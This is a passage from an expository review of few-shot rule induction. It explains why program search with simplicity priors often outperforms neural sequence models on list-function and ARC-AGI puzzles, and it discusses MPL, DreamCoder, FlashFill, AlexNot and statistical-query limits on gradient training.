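# Learning rules from a few examples: why neural sequence models trail program search, and which inductive biases close the gap

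## Inferring a rule from a handful of examples

Rule induction means inferring a general rule from particular examples and then applying it to new inputs. For example, one list function (a rule that turns one list of numbers into another) turns [1, 3, 9, 7] into [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7]. Most people notice that each number now appears twice and expect [5, 8] to become [5, 5, 8, 8]. In *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) gave this function to online volunteers, and nearly all learned the rule within three examples.

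Computer systems attempt such tasks in two main ways. Program search looks through candidate programs for one that reproduces every example. A neural sequence model, such as the transformer networks behind today's chatbots, reads the examples as a string of symbols and produces another string as its answer. On many small, structured tasks, program search recovers the rule from a few examples, while a network trained on the same examples reproduces them but fails on new inputs. Researchers disagree about why this gap exists and what would close it. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the network, how it was given the examples, and in what year.

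### Why examples alone cannot pick the rule

One pair of lists fits many rules, even though the doubling rule can feel like the only possibility. Each rule in the table below turns [1, 3, 9, 7] into [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7], but the rules give different outputs on the next input.

| Rule | Output for [6, 9, 2, 8, 0, 5] |
|---|---|
| Repeat every element twice | [6, 6, 9, 9, 2, 2, 8, 8, 0, 0, 5, 5] |
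| Repeat odd numbers twice, leave even numbers alone | [6, 9, 9, 2, 8, 0, 5, 5] |
| Repeat every element n/2 times, where n is the length of the list | [6, 6, 6, 9, 9, 9, 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8, 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5] |
| Repeat the first four elements twice, keep the rest as they are | [6, 6, 9, 9, 2, 2, 8, 8, 0, 5] |
| Ignore the input and write [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7] | [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7] |

Rule and colleagues use this same input as a further example, with the output in the first row, which eliminates the other four rules. But no finite set of examples leaves only one possible rule. "Repeat every element twice, unless the list begins with 41, in which case return an empty list" fits any set of doubling examples that doesn't include a list beginning with 41, and one can write any number of similar rules. Even so, Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based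 Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* that people tend to converge on the same explanation when the observations permit many.

The no-free-lunch theorem, explained in the textbook section *7.6 Limitations*, generalises this point. Suppose two predictors, A and B, always commit to an answer. For any training set, among all the functions consistent with it, A does better than B on the unseen inputs for exactly as many functions as B does better than A. A learner can therefore outperform others on new inputs only if it prefers some rules to others and those rules are also the ones more likely to occur in practice. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the examples. The theorem counts every function equally, including the endless exceptions for lists beginning with 41, whereas a useful bias rests on the assumption that such functions seldom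 occur.

### A prior that favours short programs

One can write a bias down as a probability. For a candidate rule h and a set of examples D, Bayes' rule gives

P(h | D) ∝ P(D | h) × P(h)

The prior, P(h), is the probability of rule h before seeing any examples. The likelihood, P(D | h), is the probability of the examples D if the rule is true. When the rule is a program that always gives the same output for the same input, the likelihood is 1 if the program reproduces every example and 0 otherwise. A common choice of prior is P(h) = 2^(−L), where L is the length of the program in bits, so each extra bit halves the prior probability.

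Length only ranks programs that fit all the examples so far. Suppose that two programs do, one of 12 bits and one of 20. Their priors are 2⁻¹² (1 in 4,096) and 2⁻²⁰ (about 1 in a million). Both have likelihood 1, so the odds are 2⁸ to 1, or 256 to 1, in favour of the shorter program. If the 12-bit program gets the next example wrong and the 20-bit program gets it right, the shorter program's likelihood falls to 0 and only the longer one remains. An error would rule out the longer program in the same way. If both get the example right, the odds stay at 256 to 1.

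In practice, a learner that adds up the weights of all surviving programs can answer differently from one that picks the shortest, because 256 different 20-bit programs that agree on the next output together carry as much weight as a single 12-bit program. A strict likelihood also gives no credit for a nearly correct output. Rule and colleagues' model, MPL, softens this by allowing a one-in-a-million chance of each deletion or addition at the end of an output list, so a program that gets the beginning of the list right still scores above one that gets nothing right.

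The length of a program also depends on the language. In the small language that Rule and colleagues used, doubling a list takes a recursive function that tests whether the list is empty, writes its first element twice, and then does the same to the remainder. In a language with a built-in "duplicate" command, it would take one word. The choice of primitives, the basic operations of the language, therefore determines much of the bias. Rule and colleagues note that all their models would probably do much better if the language contained the target functions as primitives.

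The idea of learning as a search for short programs goes back to Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, which studies the shortest descriptions of objects. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), he proposed several models for continuing a long sequence of symbols. One of them bases a sequence's prior probability on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) print it. The paper is exploratory and, according to its abstract, contains few rigorous results.

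A later paper, Solomonoff's *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, explains where the 2^(−L) comes from. If the machine's input bits are chosen by coin flips, any particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L). If one counts only programs that do not begin with another program on the list, no two can occur together, so the total probability of an output x is the sum of 2^(−L) over the programs that produce it. The same paper describes "operator induction", which is very nearly the task of this field today. The problem is to find a simple function behind pairs such as (1, 1), (7, 49) and (−3, 9), and the paper remarks that some analogy questions in IQ tests have this form.

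Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, credits Solomonoff with partly resolving the old problem in Bayesian statistics of where the prior comes from. A single universal distribution can replace any computable prior and yield almost the same predictions. But no computer can calculate that distribution exactly, so every working system approximates it. Solomonoff adds that the choice of machine, which determines the language rules are written in, matters little when there is plenty of data. With only a handful of examples, however, the choice of language can determine the answer.

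Not everyone agrees that the shortest program that fits the examples is the best choice. François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles described below, wrote in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that he did not expect the simplest such program to generalise well merely because it is the simplest. He suggested using solutions to earlier tasks to train the criterion for choosing a program.

### Searching programs and training networks

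A program search starts from a domain-specific language, a small programming language whose primitives suit one kind of task. For lists, Rule and colleagues supplied the numbers from 0 to 99, operations such as "first element" and "remaining elements", a conditional, addition and subtraction, and recursion. The search assembles a candidate program from these parts, runs it on the example inputs and discards it if any result differs from the recorded output. The simplest version in their study, Enumerate, tries candidates roughly in order of length and stops at the first that reproduces every example. It keeps that program until a new example contradicts it, then looks for the first program that fits the enlarged set. Trying shorter programs first applies the length prior without calculating probabilities, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with length.

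A rule can also fit every example and still be wrong. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, trained a language model to write candidate Python programs for grid puzzles. About 9% of the programs that fit all the examples gave a wrong answer on the test input. Roughly half of these wrong programs came from puzzles where most of the fitting programs were correct, so a majority vote would have removed them.

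A plain neural sequence model has no step in which it runs a candidate rule. The system first splits the examples into tokens, the units that the network reads. A token might be a number or a bracket. In Li and colleagues' puzzles, each coloured cell is one token and line breaks separate the rows, so a full 30-by-30 grid takes 900 tokens, not counting line breaks. The network computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far. Training compares these probabilities with the correct output. The loss, or penalty, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct tokens. Gradient descent then shifts each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats.

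Any weights that make the recorded outputs probable will satisfy this procedure, including weights that amount to "repeat only the odd numbers". Which weights training reaches depends on the architecture, the starting weights, the optimiser and what the network has already learned. Together these form the network's inductive bias. Like the length prior, this bias favours some rules over others, but nobody has a formula for it.

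A network can use the examples of a new task in three ways, and results for one often do not carry over to another. In training from scratch, the weights start at random and the examples are the network's only training data. In fine-tuning, gradient descent on the examples starts from weights already trained on other data. Fine-tuning on examples from the task that the model must solve is called test-time training. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, credit it for the top competition scores on ARC puzzles in 2024 and 2025. In in-context learning, the examples go into the model's prompt and the weights do not change, so the model can only interpret the examples with abilities from its earlier training.

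In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared training from scratch, fine-tuning and prompting, using the same 200 labelled examples per task for each. One task was parity, which means deciding whether a string of 100 bits has an odd or even number of 1s. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Networks of one to two billion weights scored 49% to 52% after training from scratch, and pretrained networks of the same size scored 50% to 51% after fine-tuning. With the examples in the prompt, open models of about 30 billion weights scored at most 53%, but OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking reached 82%, and 99% when it could use tools.

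The ranking of methods changes from task to task. When the task was to detect a fixed pattern of bits somewhere in the string, the best fine-tuned network scored 61.5%, compared with 51.5% for the best network trained from scratch and 55% for GPT-5-Thinking without tools. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the method, since the models that read the examples in a prompt were also far larger than the others. But they do show that the claim "neural networks fail at this" is too vague to test, because small networks trained from scratch on 200 examples failed at parity, while GPT-5-Thinking mostly succeeded with 200 examples in its prompt.

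Learners also differ in what they produce. In program inference, the learner first finds an explicit rule f such that f(x) = y for the example pairs, then computes f for the new input. In direct prediction, it gives the output for the new input without stating any f. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), like Li and colleagues, calls the first method "induction" and the second "transduction". These labels are awkward because "induction" means different things in computer science, philosophy and mathematics, as Case and Danger (2026) complain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*.

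Program inference need not use symbolic search, since neural networks can both write programs and predict outputs directly. Li and colleagues trained one copy of a language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, to write Python programs and another to write output grids. One can run a program on the examples and discard it if it fails, though sometimes every candidate fails. Direct prediction always yields an answer, but it gives no rule to check against the examples.

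### List functions and ARC-AGI puzzles

Much of the evidence comes from two kinds of test. One, Rule and colleagues' list functions, uses lists of up to 15 numbers between 0 and 99. On each of eleven trials per function, a participant sees an input list, types a guess at the whole output and then sees the correct answer. The learner counts as having acquired the rule on a given trial if that answer and all later ones are correct. A blind guess has about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of being right on any one trial.

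The functions vary widely in difficulty. Average human accuracy was 52% over the 100 functions that the study used to compare people with programs, and ranged from 4% to 87% on individual functions. One of the harder functions returns the third, second and first elements, then the number 4, then the fifth and seventh elements, so [7, 9, 0, 2, 6, 8, 3, 4, 6] becomes [0, 9, 7, 4, 6, 3]. About half of the participants never worked it out. Most of the participants who described their background had never programmed. The researchers picked functions expressible in their small language and mostly favoured those that suited the reasoning techniques built into MPL. The set is therefore a fair test of whether those techniques help, but a weaker guide to how the same systems would rank on rules chosen by someone else.

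ARC-AGI (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) replaces lists with coloured grids. Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. Each task shows demonstration pairs, usually two to six with a median of three, in which a hidden rule has turned an input grid into an output grid. The solver receives a new input and must construct the entire output grid, including its height and width. Grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Solvers originally had three attempts per test input and now have two.

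Every task has its own rule, so nobody can prepare a solution in advance. To keep the tasks fair, the designers use only rules that draw on what they call core knowledge, ideas that children acquire very early: objects that persist and touch, small numbers, simple geometry, and movement towards a goal.

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle in which the input contains a big object and some scattered dots. The rule is to shrink the object and give it the dots' colour. If the dots in the first demonstration are blue, a solver might suppose that the output is always blue. A demonstration with dots of another colour would rule that out and leave the intended rule. A handful of demonstrations gives conventional training very little to work with. When Liao and Gu trained an ordinary image network from scratch on each puzzle's own pairs, it solved 0.75%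 of the public evaluation puzzles.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) introduced *ARC-AGI-2*, which keeps the format of the first version but makes the rules harder. They did this partly because entrants in the 2020 competition had between them solved 49% of the first version's private tasks, mostly by brute-force program search, which the designers did not regard as a sign of reasoning. The new tasks combine several rules, apply one rule repeatedly, or make a rule depend on context.

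In one of them, coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key. If the rectangle with two holes is red, shapes with two holes must become red. A solver has to notice that the rectangles stand for something, count the holes and look up the colour. A solver that learned "two holes means red" as a fixed rule would fail on any grid with a different key.

At least two members of the public solved each task in the final evaluation sets, but people took longer than on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a successor that uses interactive games, reports an average human time of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task. Chollet and colleagues measured a lower average of 2.7 minutes in their ARC-AGI-2 tests, which is still several times the ARC-AGI-1 average.

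## The case for explicit program search

The argument for program search is that a short program that reproduces many examples is unlikely to do so by luck, because there are far fewer short programs than functions that could have produced the examples. This is the basis for a guarantee in learning theory about how well such a program will do on new inputs. The guarantee covers any rule that a short program can compute, including parity, on which small networks trained on 200 examples did no better than guessing. The hard part is finding the program, and most research on program search tries to reduce the computation this takes.

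### How many examples a short program needs

Take a programming language with an alphabet of S symbols, and a search that tries programs in order of length and returns the first one that reproduces all m examples. Singhal and colleagues give the standard bound for this procedure. If some program of length L computes the true rule, then with probability at least 1 − δ the program that the search returns has an error of at most

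(L log S + log(2L²/δ)) / m

The error is the probability of a wrong answer on a new input, and the logarithms are natural. The quantity δ allows for bad luck in the examples, such as drawing several that are nearly identical. The bound assumes that the examples and the new inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution.

In the proof, a program is bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs. Such a program reproduces m random examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are S^L strings of length L, so the probability that at least one bad program of that length survives is at most S^L × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ/(2L²) and solving for ε gives the formula. The divisor 2L² keeps the sum of these probabilities over all lengths below δ.

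For a program of 20 symbols from an alphabet of 64, L log S is 83.2. With δ = 0.05, the second term is log 16,000, or 9.7. The two add up to 92.9, so about 930 examples guarantee an error of at most 10%, with 95% confidence. There are 64²⁰ such programs, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶, but the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of that count.

### Why three examples can be enough

With three examples, the same formula gives a maximum error of 3,100%, which is uninformative. Yet nearly all of Rule and colleagues' volunteers learned the doubling rule within three examples. The bound is correct, but it describes a learner that has very weak preferences among rules and must guard against the worst case.

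A prior that favors the true rule reduces the number of examples needed. The formula treats all programs of a given length alike, but a learner with a prior P(h) can use log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ) as the numerator instead. If the prior gives the true rule a probability of 1 in 1,000, the number needed for 10% error drops from about 930 to 99.

However, no prior can reduce the required number of examples to three. Even a learner that chose a single candidate before seeing any data would need 30 examples to certify it to the same standard. A program that is wrong on 10% of inputs passes three random tests 73% of the time. To conclude anything from three examples, a learner has to assume that such nearly correct rules, like doubling with an exception for one list in ten, are rare. The assumption is allowed under Bayes' rule, but if it is false, the conclusion has no guarantee.

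The type of output also affects how many examples are needed to identify the rule. Singhal and colleagues' tasks have yes-or-no answers, which a program unrelated to the true rule gets right about half the time. It would therefore take about 120 examples to reduce 64²⁰ (2¹²⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶) unrelated programs to one. A list is much harder to match by chance. If an unrelated program matched a list output as rarely as a blind guess does, about once in 10³⁰, one example would leave roughly a million of those programs, and a second would almost certainly eliminate the rest.

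That calculation is too optimistic, because many wrong programs are similar to the right one. For example, "Repeat the first four elements twice" gives the correct output for [1, 3, 9, 7]. Well-chosen examples help rule out such programs. For each function, Rule and colleagues generated a million random sets of 11 examples and kept the set that scored best on criteria such as variety in the lengths and contents of the lists. They then compared 5,000 orderings, partly to put informative examples early. Their volunteers therefore did not learn from random examples, as the bound assumes.

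Muggleton (2023), in *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example*, considered learning a rule from a single example. When told that "alice" becomes "ECILA", most people expect "bert" to become "TREB". Muggleton defines a rule's generality, g, as the probability that a randomly drawn input-output pair fits it. Reversing and capitalising a word has a very low generality, since almost no random pair of words fits. In his Bayesian model, the expected error after m examples is at most g × (4.66 + 4 ln m)/m. After one example, this bound is 4.66g, so a rule with a generality of 0.01 has an expected error below 5%.

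This bound is weak because an error means misjudging whether a random pair fits the rule, and when g is tiny, nearly every pair fits neither the true rule nor the learner's hypothesis. A useless hypothesis that accepts only the pair "alice" and "ECILA" would have an error no greater than g. Low generality helps to explain how one example can rule out so many alternatives, but the preference for reversal over memorisation has to come from the prior and the language.

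Muggleton's program, DeepLog, shows how much the language can contribute. Its library had 62 basic relations, including ones that capitalise a letter or move letters on and off a stack. DeepLog first finds the shortest chains of library steps that lead from the example input to the output. Then it looks for the smallest set of rules that reproduces the example, trying specific rules before general ones. From the single pair "alice" and "ECILA", it found a five-clause reversing program in under a second on a laptop. In another test, DeepLog was given one route from a position on the 16th floor of a building to the exit, and produced an escape plan that works from three positions on any floor. Muggleton had built up the library while working on 57 different problems, so learning from a single example relied on a good deal of earlier work.

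### The price of trying everything

To show how long the search can take, Singhal and colleagues consider programs of 10 characters from an alphabet of 128, about the size of the standard ASCII set. There are 128¹⁰ such programs, or about 1.2 × 10²¹, and testing them all at a billion a second would take around 37,000 years. Ten characters is just enough for the Python expression sorted(xs). An eleventh character would raise the number of examples needed for 10% error by only about 50, but multiply the search time by 128.

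Sampling programs at random is no faster. The chance of drawing one particular program of length L is 1 in S^L, so finding it takes S^L draws on average. Some candidates also run forever, and no general procedure can identify all of them in advance. Searches therefore put a time limit on each run and discard any program that exceeds it.

Most strings of ten characters are not valid programs, so a search wastes less work if it builds expressions from a grammar rather than character by character. It can also use types to skip meaningless expressions such as "the second element of the number 3". The Enumerate system in Rule and colleagues' study works this way. It lists well-typed programs in bands of description length, finishing each band before starting the next, and each band covers a factor of about 4.5 in prior probability.

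### Small languages and the choice of parts

A domain-specific language reduces the search further by making each useful operation a single symbol. The winning entries in the 2020 ARC competition relied on this. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that they enumerated chains of hand-designed grid transformations, sometimes in low-level programming languages for speed, until a chain reproduced all the demonstrations. With 50 transformations, there are 6.25 million chains of four steps, which a computer can test quickly, but about 39 trillion chains of eight steps. A puzzle that combines several rules is therefore much harder for this kind of search, even when every step is in the language.

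The designer of such a language faces a trade-off that Favole, Squillero and colleagues (2026) put at the centre of their ARC solver in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*. A richer language can express more solutions, but each added symbol enlarges the search. The best set of symbols also differs from puzzle to puzzle. Moving a shape takes one operation if the program represents the shape as an object, and several if it represents only separate cells. Two green patches that meet at a corner count as one object only if diagonal contact counts as touching.

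Favole and colleagues' solver, FairlySymbolic, searches for the representation and the program together. Each candidate has a parser that turns the input grid into a graph of objects and their relations, a program that changes the graph, and a projector that draws the output grid. If the parser extracts only the features a puzzle needs, the language for that puzzle stays small.

### FlashFill: storing many programs at once

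FlashFill fills in a spreadsheet column from one or two sample entries. Sumit Gulwani of Microsoft Research described it in 2011, and Microsoft later built it into Excel. It keeps a compact description of all the programs that fit the samples, so it doesn't have to list programs one by one.

Suppose a user types the output "Lovelace A" beside the input "Ada Lovelace". The output has ten characters, so there are 2⁹, or 512, ways to cut it into consecutive pieces. A program could write each piece as fixed text or copy it from the input, and it could locate the part to copy in several ways, such as "the last word" or "the last eight characters". Each combination of these choices is a different program that fits the example, so the number of such programs is very large even for a short string.

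However, the output has only 55 pieces, counting every stretch from one character to a later one. For each piece, FlashFill stores the set of expressions that would produce it. A program that fits the example consists of a sequence of pieces that covers the output from beginning to end, with one expression chosen for each piece. A structure with 55 entries can thus represent an enormous number of programs.

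If the user adds "Turing A" beside "Alan Turing", FlashFill builds the same structure for the second example and keeps only what the two structures have in common. This eliminates the fixed text "Lovelace" and "the last eight characters" but keeps "the last word". The rule for the final letter is still ambiguous, because both first names begin with A and the fixed text "A" fits as well as "the first letter". FlashFill has to choose by ranking the remaining programs, unless the user supplies a third example such as "Hopper G" for "Grace Hopper".

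The technique depends on working backwards from an output to the expressions that could have produced it. This is easy for copying text but harder for arithmetic, where many pairs of numbers have the same sum. FlashFill is therefore very fast within its own kind of task, but the technique does not carry over to every language one might want to search.

### DreamCoder: learning the library

In the systems described so far, a person supplies the basic operations. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, adds to them. It searches for programs that solve a collection of tasks, then looks for fragments that recur in the solutions. It adds a fragment to its library when doing so reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions. It also trains a neural network to predict, from a task's examples, which library functions are likely to be useful. The next round of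 search uses the larger library and the network's predictions.

To see why this can help so much, suppose a 20-symbol program uses the same 8-symbol fragment twice. If the fragment becomes one new symbol, the program shrinks to 6 symbols. With 64 symbols in the original language, the number of candidates of the required length falls from about 10³⁶ to 65⁶, or 75 billion. But every program that does not use the new symbol becomes slightly harder to find. For 20-symbol programs, the number of candidates rises by about 36%, so a library helps only if later tasks reuse its contents.

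On list tasks, DreamCoder learned a function that returns the nth-largest element. It could then sort a list with a short program that applies this function for each value of n in turn. The same program written in the original primitives would be far too long for enumeration to find.

DreamCoder already combines search with a neural network. According to Favole and colleagues, an adaptation of DreamCoder was the first system to bring neural networks into program search on ARC, using them to guide which programs to try. Rule and colleagues' Enumerate uses DreamCoder's fast enumeration algorithm but not its library learning or neural network, so its results are weak evidence of how the complete system would have performed.

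### Programs that revise programs

Rule and colleagues' MetaProgram Learner (MPL) achieves short descriptions in another way. Its language has ordinary primitives, such as "first element", and eight metaprimitives, which take a program and return a revised one. A metaprogram is an expression built from both kinds. Running it on the examples produces an ordinary program that can be applied to new lists.

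The doubling rule needs three metaprimitives. MPL starts from the empty program and applies them in the order below. F is the unknown function. The colon puts an element at the front of a list, so 1 : [3, 9, 7] is [1, 3, 9, 7].

| Operation | Program after the operation |
|---|---|
| Empty program | No rules |
| MemorizeAll | F([1, 3, 9, 7]) = [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7], F([9, 2]) = [9, 9, 2, 2], and so on for each example |
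| Recurse | F(1 : [3, 9, 7]) = 1 : 1 : F([3, 9, 7]), F(3 : [9, 7]) = 3 : 3 : F([9, 7]), and so on down to F([]) = [] |
| AntiUnify | F(x : y) = x : x : F(y), with F([]) = [] |

MemorizeAll copies the examples into the program as rules. The program then reproduces all the data but cannot produce an answer for any other list. MemorizeAll is useful because the other metaprimitives can then work on the examples directly.

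The Recurse step rewrites each example on the assumption that it contains a smaller case of the same problem. It assigns two output elements to the first input element and sets the rest of the output equal to F applied to the rest of the list. This makes the program longer, because each example becomes several rules, but the new rules all have the same form.

AntiUnify compares the rules and finds the most specific rule that covers them. It keeps the parts they share and replaces the parts that differ with variables, using the same variable wherever the same difference recurs. In the first two rules on the Recurse line, 1 appears in one rule where the other has 3 in three places, so all three become x. The lists [3, 9, 7] and [9, 7] become y. When applied to [5, 8], the resulting program writes 5 twice, then 8 twice, and stops at the empty list.

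The rule's metaprogram consists of these three operations, the empty program, and a choice of how to align the lists. The ordinary program for doubling has about 14 symbols. In the study, 82.8% of the metaprograms that MPL found were at least as simple as the programs they produced. The examples already contain much of the answer's structure, and a metaprogram can extract that structure without writing it out in full.

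The harder function returns the third, second and first elements, the number 4, and then the fifth and seventh elements. It needs even less, only MemorizeAll followed by AntiUnify, although it takes several examples. The first input is [7, 9, 0, 2, 6, 8, 3, 4, 6] and the second is [1, 7, 8, 2, 5, 6, 1]. Both have a 2 in fourth place, so comparing just these two gives a rule that applies only to lists with a 2 there. The third input, [6, 7, 1, 3, 2, 0, 8, 9, 4, 5], has a 3 there, which turns the 2 into a variable. The 4 in the output stays fixed because it appears in every example. People who worked out this function usually needed three to five examples.

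Of the remaining metaprimitives, Memorize adds a single example, Delete removes a rule, and Variable replaces part of a rule with a variable. Compose splits the function into two functions that run one after the other, and Subproblem picks out a smaller problem to solve separately. MPL can also write an ordinary program directly, without metaprimitives.

MPL searches by making random changes to a metaprogram, for example by inserting a metaprimitive or regenerating one branch. It scores the new version on simplicity and fit, and usually keeps it if the score improves. The simplicity score averages two log-priors, one for the metaprogram and one for the program it produces. The metaprogram's prior alone would favour a metaprogram containing only MemorizeAll, which is very short and reproduces every example, but the program it produces is long and only repeats those examples. When Rule and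 colleagues removed either prior, performance fell sharply.

### People and programs on 100 list functions

The 100 functions in the comparison come from a set of 250 that Rule and colleagues wrote. The human results come from 389 online volunteers, who each worked on ten random functions from that set, so about 16 people saw each function. The researchers had excluded 106 others, mostly for signs of low effort such as rushing or repeating the same response. One criterion was fewer than ten correct answers, and excluding people on that basis could have inflated the human scores. But in a replication with volunteers from another recruitment service, the same criteria excluded only one person, and average accuracy was higher.

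Each computer system received the same sequence of examples as the volunteers and predicted the next output on every trial. The table shows the results with the larger of two search budgets.

| System | Method | Search per trial | Functions learned, compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPL | Random changes to metaprograms | 500,000 steps | Human level |
| Fleet | Random changes to ordinary programs | 500,000 steps | Human level |
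| Enumerate | Every program, roughly shortest first | 10 minutes, over 1 million steps | At or below the 25th percentile |
| Metagol | Exhaustive search for logic programs that match templates | 10 minutes, over 1 billion steps | At or below the 25th percentile |
| RobustFill | A neural network proposes programs, after three days of training on 1.6 million random ones | 10 minutes, about 10,000 steps | At or below the 25th percentile |
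| Codex | OpenAI's 2021 code-writing language model | One Python answer | About the 25th percentile |

Enumerate and Metagol failed on most functions because the target programs were too long to reach, even after a billion steps. More computing time would help them very little because the number of programs grows so fast with length. MPL and Fleet did better because they improve a partly successful program step by step instead of trying every shorter one first.

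The comparison between MPL and Fleet is the most informative because both search the same set of ordinary programs. Metaprimitives change only which of these programs are easy for MPL to find. With ten examples of each function, MPL's best programs had a higher average score after 5,000 steps than Fleet's had after 5 million. When Rule and colleagues cut the budget from 500,000 steps per trial to 5,000, the number of functions that Fleet learned dropped sharply, while MPL kept at least 84% of its earlier rate. After five trials of ten steps each, MPL outperformed Enumerate, Metagol and RobustFill with their full budgets.

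Rule and colleagues also asked whether a person could plausibly search this much. The median response took 14.7 seconds, and a quarter took longer than 29.5 seconds. A slow responder would have time for 3,000 to 6,000 search steps if each hypothesis took 5 to 10 milliseconds to consider, but only 30 to 60 if each took half a second to a second. MPL's results stayed within the range of human performance even with 20 steps per trial.

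Counting steps favours MPL somewhat, since a single use of AntiUnify compares many rules and does more work than one of Fleet's random edits. But a thousandfold difference is hard to explain by that alone.

MPL found correct non-recursive programs in 97.0% of runs on functions that do not need recursion, but found recursive solutions in only 34.4% of runs on functions that do. It never made a correct prediction on 12 functions, all of which involve recursion, and for 11 of them it had no metaprimitive that suited the pattern. Some of these functions are easy for people, such as reversing a list, adding up its elements or finding the largest, each with an average human accuracy well above 50%. MPL's advantage comes from the ways of revising programs that the researchers supplied. Search was fast where one of these suited the function and slow elsewhere, which gives some support to the objection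 that the primitives are fitted to the tasks.

The study is weaker evidence about neural networks. All six systems look for a program, so the results don't show how well a network that predicts the output list directly would have done. The test was particularly hard for Codex because Rule and colleagues took a single answer and cut it off at the first line break, which ruled out any function body longer than one line. Codex also dates from 2021, so its score is little evidence about the language models of 2026.

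### AlexNot: ARC puzzles without a neural network

List functions suit program search unusually well because a few operations are enough to describe them. ARC puzzles are harder because a program must also identify the objects in a grid. Case and Danger built AlexNot to test how well a system with no neural network could solve them.

AlexNot looks for the programs that best compress a puzzle's examples, weighing a program's errors against its complexity. The textbook version scores a program by adding its length to the length of a list of corrections to its output. On a 30-by-30 grid, it takes about 10 bits to identify a wrong cell and about 3 more to give the right colour. Ten corrections therefore take about 130 bits, and a change that fixes all ten cells improves the score if it lengthens the program by less than that. A search can use this score to measure progress among imperfect programs,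 all of which a strict test would reject.

An evolutionary search can use that information. It keeps a population of candidate programs, alters them, and lets the better ones produce more of the next generation. AlexNot guides the search with hand-written pattern-matchers for core-knowledge ideas, such as movement and counting. It also returns a range of plausible answers, weighted approximately by probability, instead of a single best one. This is useful on ARC-AGI-2, where a solver has two attempts at each test grid.

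Program search depends heavily on how it measures partial success. If a program draws a five-by-five square one column too far to the right, ten cells are wrong, though one small change would fix them all. Favole and colleagues' FairlySymbolic, which also evolves programs without a neural network, therefore compares the number, colour, shape and position of objects as well as individual cells. Favole and colleagues also cite an earlier evolutionary ARC solver by Fischer and colleagues. Its overall results were modest, but random search over the same language solved no test tasks, so selection contributed something.

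AlexNot scored 13.33% on the ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation set, the equivalent of 16 of its 120 tasks. It used 30 seconds of processor time per task, which cost $0.000035. Case and Danger call the score comparable to the top three private scores of 2025, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. The comparison is a little generous, since developers can inspect the public tasks but not the private ones, and the 2025 winner scored 24.03%. Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept. They have also combined it with a neural solver and adapted it to find differential equations.

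A score of 13.33% is a real achievement for a system that learned nothing from data beforehand, on puzzles whose designers tried to exclude anything brute force could solve. But it is far below the 91.25% that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports for the best private entry of 2026. Some of the strongest new systems still write programs and test them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22 on the competition's public leaderboard. It uses agents running on a large language model to write transformation programs, run them and revise the results.

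## The case that gradient training wastes examples

Program search needs few examples but a great deal of computation. With gradient descent, each training step takes little computation, but on some rules the network may need far more examples than the length of the rule would suggest. The usual theoretical explanation is that gradient descent uses its examples only through averages, and that for some short rules these averages contain almost no information about the rule. Theorists have proved this limit for certain idealised forms of training, but it explains less about real networks, whose failures also depend heavily on their architecture.

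### A rule hidden in ten positions

The standard example is a parity rule with a hidden subset. Each input is a string of 100 random bits, of which only 10 matter. The label is 1 if the number of 1s among those 10 bits is odd, and 0 if even. The learner has to predict the labels of new strings without being told which positions matter.

There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ possible subsets of ten positions, so specifying the right one takes about 44 bits. Each label supplies at most one bit, so no learner can reliably identify the subset from fewer than about 44 examples. A learner that could test every subset would need only about ten more examples, since each label rules out about half of the remaining wrong subsets.

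Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, is also much faster than testing every subset. Each position gets an unknown, equal to 1 if the position matters and 0 if it doesn't. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the unknowns at the positions where the input has a 1 add up to the label, so each example is an equation. About 110 random examples almost always determine all 100 unknowns, and a computer can solve the equations in a fraction of a second. A network's failure on this task therefore can't be explained by too little information in the examples or by the lack of a fast algorithm.

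### What an average reveals

The argument against gradient descent comes from the statistical-query model, which the computer scientist Michael Kearns developed in the 1990s. A statistical-query learner chooses a function of the input and label and receives its average over all examples, which may be off by a small amount. It never receives an individual example. Gradient descent is similar because it changes each weight according to an average over a batch of examples.

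For many rules, averages help a learner find the bits that matter. Suppose the label were 1 whenever most of 11 hidden bits were 1. Each hidden bit would match the label on 62% of inputs, and the remaining bits would match it on 50%, so a learner could find the hidden bits one at a time.

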